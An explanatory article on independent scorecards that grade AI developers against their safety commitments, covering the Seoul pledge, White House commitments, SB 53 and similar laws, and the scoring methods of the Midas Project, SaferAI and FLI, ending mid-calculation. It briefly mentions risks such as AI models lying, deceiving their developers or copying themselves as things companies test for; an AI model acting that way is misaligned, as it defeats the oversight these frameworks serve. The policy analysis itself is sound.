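# Watchdog scorecards that grade AI developers against their safety commitments

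## What the scorecards are and which promises they check

In AI safety, a watchdog scorecard is a set of grades or verdicts that an independent group publishes on several AI companies. The group compares the available evidence with what the companies have promised to do about severe risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. It then publishes a letter grade, a percentage or a notice of violation. The main groups are AI Lab Watch, The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). None of them has legal power over the companies, and they work mostly from documents the companies put online.

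### Basic terms

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies say "model card"), which reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place.

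Most frameworks rest on rules of the form "if the model can do X, we will do Y". For example, a company might write that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company will hold back the release until safeguards block such help. X is a threshold, the level of capability or behaviour that triggers the response. Some thresholds are numbers. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's August 2025 framework bars the company from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Other thresholds are described in words, and careful readers can disagree about whether a model has reached them.

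METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its list of their common elements (METR, 2025) includes capability thresholds, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), measures against misuse of a deployed model, and conditions under which the company will halt its deployment plans. An outsider can check a framework only as far as the company has filled in these parts. If a company sets a threshold but doesn't say what it will do when a model reaches it, a grader has no commitment to compare with the company's conduct.

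### Where the promises come from

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release with some help from outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. More companies joined later. The signatories did not have to write a safety framework or set thresholds.

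The next pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

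The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The rest of the pledge, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, to set out what they would do if a model reached one, and to keep improving their ability to do all of this. "In the extreme", they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

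In Outcome 2, a single paragraph on accountability, the companies promised to adhere to everything under Outcome 1 and to assign the roles and resources for doing so. In Outcome 3, on transparency, they agreed to inform the public about how they were carrying out the commitments, and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics help assess the risks of the companies' models and the companies' adherence to their own frameworks.

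The date is the easiest part to check, since a company either had a framework online by 10 February 2025 or did not. Much of the rest is looser. The phrase "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, is typical discretionary language, meaning wording that leaves a company free not to act. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society, and they may change their approach over time as long as they publish their reasons. A sentence in the note on definitions at the end is more useful to graders, who can cite it against any company whose thresholds are too vague to test: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

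Company frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments. The first dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve frameworks from twelve developers. All of the developers except Magic and NVIDIA are original Seoul signatories. The list omits IBM and Samsung, although METR had noted in March 2025 that both had published similar documents in response to the pledge. The number of companies that have "published a framework" therefore depends on which documents count as one.

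A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause development when it published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. A grader therefore needs the version in force on the day in question.

In Europe, the relevant document is the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories of its safety chapter must write a framework, follow it, and send it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary at most, so outside graders may not see the full framework.

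### How SB 53 turns a promise into a legal duty

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026, is the first of three American state laws built around safety frameworks. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

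AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models that the company uses internally. The company decides what to write on each subject, and the text contains no list of forbidden capabilities and no required safeguards.

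The words "comply with" make the framework legally binding. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For example, a large developer might write in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release. Releasing a model without that test in 2026 would breach California law, even though SB 53 does not itself require outside testing. In 2024, the same broken promise would have been a matter for the company's reputation.

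Several other provisions matter to anyone who wants to grade a company:

- When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet its framework. It may do this in a system card.
- If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification.
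- It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Together these provisions give outsiders a dated rulebook and, for each launch, a dated account of what the company did under it.

The law still limits what watchdogs can see and do. Companies may redact documents to protect trade secrets or security. The summaries of risk from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so a watchdog that believes it has found a violation can only publish its reasoning and ask for an investigation. The Midas Project did so in February 2026 over an OpenAI model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low standard, because a company can adopt whatever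 plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

A company can also keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with the law. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, recounts that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, and says it has risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. If that reading is right, a grader who catches Anthropic breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy has not necessarily found a violation of SB 53.

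People disagree about whether the state should leave so much to the companies. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the design in *Trust but Verify* as a way to learn. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, and companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and gives public bodies some means of verifying the companies' claims. Gallagher counters that companies have used this freedom to write standards that are easy to meet, and that a $1 million penalty does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but has since asked for more regulation. It wants the law to require monitoring of new models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

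New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same pattern. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendments that matched the act's revenue threshold to California's and brought its penalties closer to California's. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law takes effect before its requirement to have a framework does.

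| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
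| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services for certain provisions | Attorney General |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because the large developers operate in all three states. But until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, none of the laws requires an independent auditor to check whether a company followed its framework. Outside groups have been doing rougher checks of this kind since 2024.

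### Who the raters are

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) describes it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. Stein-Perlman listed actions that frontier developers should take to improve safety and scored companies on them, then rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and added a second website on companies' risk assessments. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the rebuild, says that Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, and its scores predate SB 53.

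The Midas Project is an American nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, its executive director. It is funded by donations and says it takes no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, nor money from their leaders. It runs two trackers. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, released in February 2025 as the pledge's deadline passed, rates each signatory on the pledge. Watchtower is a running record of changes to company safety policies and of apparent violations. Watchtower was still active in 2026, with analyses of model launches and policy changes from February of that year. The Seoul tracker is tied to a single deadline, so readers should check the date of an entry before relying on it.

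SaferAI is a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. Its staff adapted methods that other industries have used for decades into a rating system for AI developers, as they explain in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. The early ratings went up to 5. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* covered a new round, SaferAI was scoring safety frameworks in percentages on 65 criteria. In December 2025, its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues published an assessment of twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Several companies, including Anthropic, have rewritten their frameworks since then, so the December scores are partly out of date.

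FLI is the largest of the four groups and the most regular publisher. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs the nonprofit, and much of its money comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it in 2021. In its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. The first three editions appeared in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The fourth and current one, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies on 37 items, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. FLI also surveys the companies, so its graders see some information that the companies had not published.

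### Three questions behind a grade

A grade may measure whether a company kept its promise, whether the promise was any good, or whether the company is safe. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another in the same month.

Whether a company kept its promise is the narrowest of these questions. To answer it, a grader needs the text of the promise, a date and a fact about what the company did. Watchtower's analyses of violations mainly address this question, as does any case under SB 53. A good result can mean very little if the promise required little. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document is so easy to satisfy.

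SaferAI's ratings mainly measure the quality of a company's promises. Its researchers compare the company's written framework with what sound risk management would require. A company can score well by writing a careful document, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone at the company acts on it.

FLI and AI Lab Watch come closest to assessing whether a company is safe. They grade a company on what it does, whether or not it promised to do it. Most readers want to know whether a company is safe, but this is also the hardest thing to establish from outside, because it depends on security practices, internal tests and management decisions that companies rarely describe in full.

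In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that two Chinese developers, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek, had not published safety frameworks. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, so it had missed their deadline by more than a year. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen signatories and so had not broken a Seoul promise. SaferAI would have had no framework to read from either company. FLI could still assess both, because its index also covers conduct that no company has promised.

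## Grading companies on a public pledge

When several companies sign the same pledge, a grader can hold all of them to one text. The grader usually has to split the pledge into separate duties first, because one paragraph may contain half a dozen and a company may meet only some of them.

According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to set thresholds, monitor how close a model is to breaching them, take input from trusted actors, explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. Outsiders can check whether a framework contains thresholds, an explanation and examples, but they cannot see whether staff really monitor how close a model is to breaching the thresholds unless the company publishes the results. If a framework has thresholds but no examples, the grader must decide how much credit to give it.

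In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project graded companies on each component of the Seoul pledge. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford did similar grading, in far more detail, for the commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onward.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston released the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due, and The Midas Project (2025) announced the results nine days later. Ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had fallen short on at least one component of the pledge. Six companies got an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

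Assuming that no company met every component and still got an F, six of the sixteen companies fulfilled the pledge, four fulfilled part of it and six failed outright. The letter grades also reflect the quality of what each company wrote, and none of the six that fulfilled every component got above a B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, though it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

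Meta's framework includes a security component that commits the company to little. It offers protection against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Meta decides what is commercially practicable. A grader who checks only whether the framework describes security measures will give Meta credit without considering how weak the commitment is.

The six Fs appear to have gone to the only six original signatories missing from METR's list of published frameworks as of December 2025: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. If so, an F meant that the grader had found no acceptable framework. IBM and Samsung are the doubtful cases, because both had published similar documents that some graders might accept.

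At the launch, Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. The grades were one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Johnston also invited corrections and planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies, so the February 2025 figures may not match later grades on the site. The verdict on the pledge's components is a better guide than the letter grade for readers who only want to know whether a company kept the pledge.

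### How eight White House commitments became thirty criteria

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They published every score with the reason for it, so their study is the easier of the two to learn from and to challenge.

The White House had written eight commitments in general language, without saying what would count as meeting them. The researchers took phrases from the text word for word and turned each into a yes-or-no criterion. Some commitments produced more criteria than others:

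| Commitment | Criteria | Example of a criterion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | Red-team with outside experts | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | Share non-public information with government | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | Run a programme to detect insider threats | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | Offer bounties or prizes for finding flaws | 34% |
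| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | Watermark images or record their origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | Report the model's limitations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | Protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | Support AI training for students and workers | 35% |

The same eight subjects appear in the opening of the Seoul commitments, where the signatories affirm a list of "current best practices". A grader could therefore apply much of this rubric to the Seoul signatories too.

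Each company gets either a 1 or a 0 on each criterion. Partial credit for a commitment comes only from adding up its criteria, so a company that meets two of the three criteria on weight security scores 67% for that commitment.

Anthropic's score on the access criterion illustrates the method. The White House text calls for "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues specified that a company must restrict access to the weights themselves, and that controls on data or code don't count. Anthropic, whose flagship model at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a 0 because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. It earned a point on each of the other two criteria, for describing security controls designed to protect its weights and for indicating that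 it had an insider risk programme, so it scored 67% for the commitment.

That is a strict reading, and the researchers did not apply it evenly. OpenAI earned the point by describing an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Google earned it for limiting access to staff who need it for business purposes, though the recorded reason does not mention weights. Cohere got a 0 for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure, because protecting cloud infrastructure "is not equivalent to securing access to model weights". Google might lose its point under the standard applied to Cohere.

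Yes-or-no scoring is harshest where a criterion combines several requirements. To pass the criterion on red-teaming coverage, a company had to test for every risk the White House listed, from weapons and cyberattacks to a model copying itself. Google got a 0 because its technical report for its Gemini models described tests on a broad range of risks but not on the effects of models interacting with other systems and using tools. Adobe, for which the researchers found no relevant evidence, got the same score.

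### Evidence and results

Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis because they believed a company should control its own score by deciding what to disclose. They collected the main documents for each company by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more on each of the 480 combinations of company and criterion.

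Companies did not get credit just for saying they had met a commitment. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers gave Meta credit for that under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they believed required sharing more than what was already public.

Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That is less agreement than it sounds, because companies received a point in just over half of the cases, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

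OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 24 (80.0%), Google with 23 (76.7%) and Microsoft with 22 (73.3%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, although the abstract of the conference version gives 54%. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven criteria per company, so the order of the top four is much less certain than the gap between OpenAI and Apple.

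The companies' ranking also depends on how the criteria are weighted. In the headline figures, each criterion has equal weight, so public reporting, with seven criteria, counts more than three times as much as third-party reporting, with two. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, the average score falls to 49%, and Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%).

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap comes from the rubric, because forum membership alone earned two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Those two points account for less than 7 percentage points, so most of the gap has another cause. Early signing explains little by itself,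 since Inflection AI signed in the first group in July 2023 but never joined the forum, and it scored 37%.

Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, regardless of what it did there. Points like this are weak evidence that a company shared anything useful.

### When a criterion does not apply

Some companies signed promises that had little to do with their business. Eight of the 16 did not make models that generate audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default, which helps explain the 92% average for the watermarking commitment. The other eight averaged about 84%.

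These default points also affect the overall scores. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without the four criteria, it scores 20 out of 26, or 77%, level with Google. Cohere drops from 43% to 35%.

The scoring of Palantir also changes the study's best-known finding, the poor result on model weight security. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among the 11. But the detailed scores in the full version give Palantir 100%, because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models and so awarded it the points by default. On those scores, the average is 22.9% and ten companies are at zero. Leaving Palantir out gives an average of 18%. Security looks weak on all three figures, but anyone who quotes one should know how Palantir was counted.

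When a criterion doesn't apply to a company, leaving it out is usually better than passing or failing the company by default. A pass gives the company credit for a promise it never had to keep, and a fail penalizes it for not protecting something it doesn't have. The drawback of leaving criteria out is that companies then have different maximum scores, so the grader has to publish the number of criteria behind each percentage.

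### When there is no public evidence

A harder problem arises when a criterion does apply and the grader finds nothing. In the White House study, a 0 means that the search did not turn up enough public evidence. It does not mean that the company failed to act. The scores for insider threat detection, meaning systems for catching staff who might steal or leak a model, show how much a single digit can hide:

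| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy indicates that a programme exists | 1 |
| Meta | It said it intended to have one, without evidence that it did | 0 |
| IBM | It sells related services but does not clearly say it uses them for its own models | 0 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Palantir | Not a frontier developer, so a pass by default | 1 |

It would be surprising if IBM sold such services and had no protection of its own. Meta's zeros on weight security are ambiguous for another reason. The commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta's flagship at the time was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download. Meta still had to protect the weights before release, but a thief had less to gain from stealing them than from stealing weights that a company never releases.

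Whether silence should count as failure depends on what the company promised. In the commitment on public reporting, companies promised to publish certain information, so a missing report is a breach. The same is true of the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised to publish. But when the companies promised the White House that they would guard against insider threats, they did not promise to tell the public about that work. A company could run an excellent programme and still get a 0 because it never mentioned it.

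Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. They still think it fair to score companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that each criterion on weight security was met by at least one company, so others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk.

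This is a good argument for disclosing that a safeguard exists, because a thief learns almost nothing from knowing that OpenAI has a system for managing access to its weights. It is a weaker argument for disclosing how the system works, and without that detail an outsider can't tell whether the system is any good. A company can therefore earn credit on this criterion with a sentence that is easy to write and that nobody outside can check. The 17% or 23% for weight security is best read as a measure of how much companies said about their security at the end of 2024, and it doesn't show that most of them had left their models unprotected.

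The Seoul commitments address secrecy more directly. If a company withholds details because publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, AGORA's text calls for it to share them with trusted actors, including its home government. An outside grader can't see these private disclosures but can ask the company whether it made them.

A fair grader should count "we found no evidence" separately from "we found evidence that the company did not do it", and publish both counts. The White House study scores both as 0, but it includes the reasons for its scores, so a reader can separate the two.

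### The Seoul pledge in FLI's index

FLI gives the Seoul pledge much less space. The pledge is one of 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index. It belongs to a group of ten on information sharing, which also includes whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice and whether it answered FLI's survey.

Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed the pledge, counting Google's signature for Google DeepMind. Z.ai still had no published framework, and Mistral AI appears to have none either. The Future of Life Institute urges Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", and METR's December 2025 list includes no framework from the company.

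Readers can't tell from the grades alone whether a company kept its Seoul promise. FLI's reviewers grade the information-sharing indicators as a group and decide for themselves how much weight to give each one, so breaking the promise doesn't lower the grade by a fixed amount. Z.ai got a D for information sharing and Mistral a D-. xAI, which has published a framework, also got a D.

Unlike the other two scorecards, FLI deals with missing evidence by asking the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned its survey, which includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company can use its answers to describe unpublished work, so the lack of a public record need not count against it. But the answers show mainly what a company is willing to say about itself, whereas others can check a published document and hold the company to it. A reader should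 therefore check the source, in the appendices where FLI prints its evidence, before relying on any finding that Anthropic or Meta has largely carried out the Seoul pledge.

### What each method would catch

The three scorecards are good at finding different failures. If a company signs a pledge and never publishes the promised framework, the Seoul tracker shows this most clearly because it focuses on those frameworks. FLI also notices, but its broader grade can hide the failure.

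A company might instead publish a framework full of escape clauses. The tracker can give such a framework a lower letter grade because it takes quality into account, but the White House method would often still give it credit. Where a commitment was vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organisations, for example, earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

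The most serious failure is when a company has a good framework and ignores it. The White House method can't detect this unless the company publishes evidence against itself, because the researchers excluded journalism and leaks. Johnston considered implementation where there was evidence of it, but the tracker appeared on the day the frameworks were due, before companies had much time to break them. The Future of Life Institute has a better chance of detecting it, because it looks at conduct as well as documents and reassesses the same companies in each edition. In July 2026 it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger line, a change that a study with a single cut-off date would have missed.

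FLI's wider scope makes its grades harder to check. FLI averages the grades of seven reviewers and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out how much a particular broken promise lowered a company's grade. With the White House study, anyone who disagrees about a point can find the reason for it, change the score and recalculate the result.

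## Grading the text of a safety framework

The Seoul commitments left companies largely free to decide what to put in their safety frameworks. SaferAI grades the text of these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For each score, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

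Anthropic scored highest, with a total of 34%. How bad that is depends on what a framework would have to contain to score 100%.

### Where the criteria come from

The benchmark is a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and co-authors, who adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance to frontier AI. Campos and two co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on the ratings that use it.

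Under this approach, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. For example, it might accept less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. It can't measure that chance directly before it releases a model, so it uses two kinds of indirect measures. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of bypass attempts that succeed.

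The company then pairs the two. It might decide that once a model reaches a certain score on the hacking test, no more than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed. If it can't make the safeguards that strong, it should stop development or deployment until it can.

Besides the usual rule that "if the model can do X, we will do Y", the benchmark requires the company to show that doing Y would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. To show this, the company needs risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm.

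SaferAI sorts the 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | Criteria | What the researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Coverage of known risks, a search for unknown ones, and risk models |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | A risk tolerance, and thresholds for both dangers and safeguards |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and continued monitoring |
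| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency |

The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for the part of its index on safety frameworks.

### Why system cards no longer count

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reports that every company fell far short of a score above 4 out of 5, which SaferAI considered strong. For the 65-criteria ratings, the researchers read only the frameworks.

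Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a system card or a paper may describe something the company did once. Counting everything would favour large companies, which publish far more than small ones. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% on both criteria for finding unknown risks, although Anthropic had described its methods for open-ended red-teaming in 2022. In this testing, people look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's framework didn't mention the methods, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether they were a lasting policy or a finished experiment.

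Because SaferAI grades the text of a framework, it ignores good evidence about what companies do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. SaferAI had given OpenAI only 25% for having outsiders replicate its tests, because the framework let OpenAI decide whether to involve them. These findings are compatible, since OpenAI could use outside testers for every launch and still be free to stop without breaking its framework.

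Companies that write at length also keep an advantage when graders read only their frameworks. Amazon's framework has an appendix with nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses. The framework got 90% for defining its security measures precisely, although it did not explain how those measures would differ for a more dangerous model.

### How the researchers score a criterion

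Each criterion has a checklist of things the framework should contain. The researchers compare the text with the checklist and choose one of seven scores. Amazon's framework alone received six of them:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned | Amazon names no executive risk officer |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Amazon's senior leaders review safety plans, but it has no risk committee |
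| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details | Amazon promises not to deploy a dangerous model without safeguards, but not to pause development |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps | Amazon uses outside testers, but does not say whether they have an auditor's independence |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps | Amazon explains who decides on a launch and on what basis |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive | Amazon's security measures |
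| 100% | The highest possible standard | Anthropic's schedule for testing its models |

The steps are smaller near the ends than in the middle because the researchers wanted to distinguish a company that says nothing about a subject from one that at least mentions it. A company can therefore earn points for passing mentions. Most of Cohere's scores above zero are 10%, and its total is 8%.

Anthropic's testing schedule received the only 100% among the 780 scores. Its policy set the interval between tests both by time and by the growth in computing power used for training.

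Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise such as "we will". Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should let staff, regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and they can't do that if the company has left its plans open.

Hedged wording such as "may" carries no fixed deduction, and its effect on scores is uneven. G42 got 25% for seeking outside advice on its monitoring of safeguards "as deemed appropriate". But on the criterion for pausing development, xAI got 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions. OpenAI also got 50%, although it had committed to "halt further development" when a model reached its critical thresholds. OpenAI lost points for not saying when it would withdraw a model already in use, but its promise to halt was much firmer than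 xAI's.

Some people think vague wording is reasonable because nobody yet knows which safety practices will work for future models. Some also argue that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. That is a fair argument if the framework is mainly meant to help the company learn. But if outsiders are supposed to use it to hold the company to account, as they are under SB 53, a commitment that says the company "may" do something gives them very little to check. Stelling and colleagues take no position on which purpose frameworks should serve, but their scoring rule favours accountability.

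One researcher first scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check whether the reasons were sound and whether similar passages had received similar scores. Altogether they read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

Unlike the White House study, SaferAI has no figure for how often its scorers agreed, because only one person did the initial scoring of each item. The researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They mainly answer that readers can check the reasoning.

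### One criterion worked through

One criterion for risk identification is whether independent experts have validated the company's risk models. According to the checklist, these experts should have relevant expertise and be accountable for their opinions on the final models. If a company doesn't use outside reviewers, it should explain why.

The researchers found a relevant passage in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, about audits of the security programme that Anthropic would need for its more dangerous models. Anthropic expected the audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results".

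The passage mentions outside validation, but the researchers considered "we expect" weak language, and Anthropic had not described the expertise the outsiders would need.

**Score.** 50%.

**Suggested improvement.** Anthropic should have outsiders validate its models of how AI could cause harm, as well as those for its security programme.

Amazon got 25% on the same criterion. It had committed to "partnering" with governments, experts and other companies on threat modelling, which suggests that outsiders give advice on it but not that they validate the result. The researchers wanted Amazon to explain how outsiders would validate the result and, ideally, to name them.

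Anthropic's score of 50% looks generous. The passage covered threats to the company's security, such as the theft of a model, but not its main risks, such as help with biological weapons. It was also weaker than a firm promise. A stricter grader could defend a score of 25%, the same as Amazon's.

Cutting Anthropic's score on this criterion from 50% to 25% would lower its total by only half a percentage point. The criterion makes up 20% of the score for risk modelling, which makes up 40% of risk identification, which makes up 25% of the total, so its overall weight is 2%.

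### From 65 scores to one percentage

The researchers combine the scores in stages. For Anthropic, the calculation that starts with the risk modelling criteria goes like this:

- **Risk modelling.** Anthropic got 25% for its use and publication of risk models (weight 40%), 21.25% for its method (40%) and 50% for outside validation (20%). The weighted average is 28.5%.
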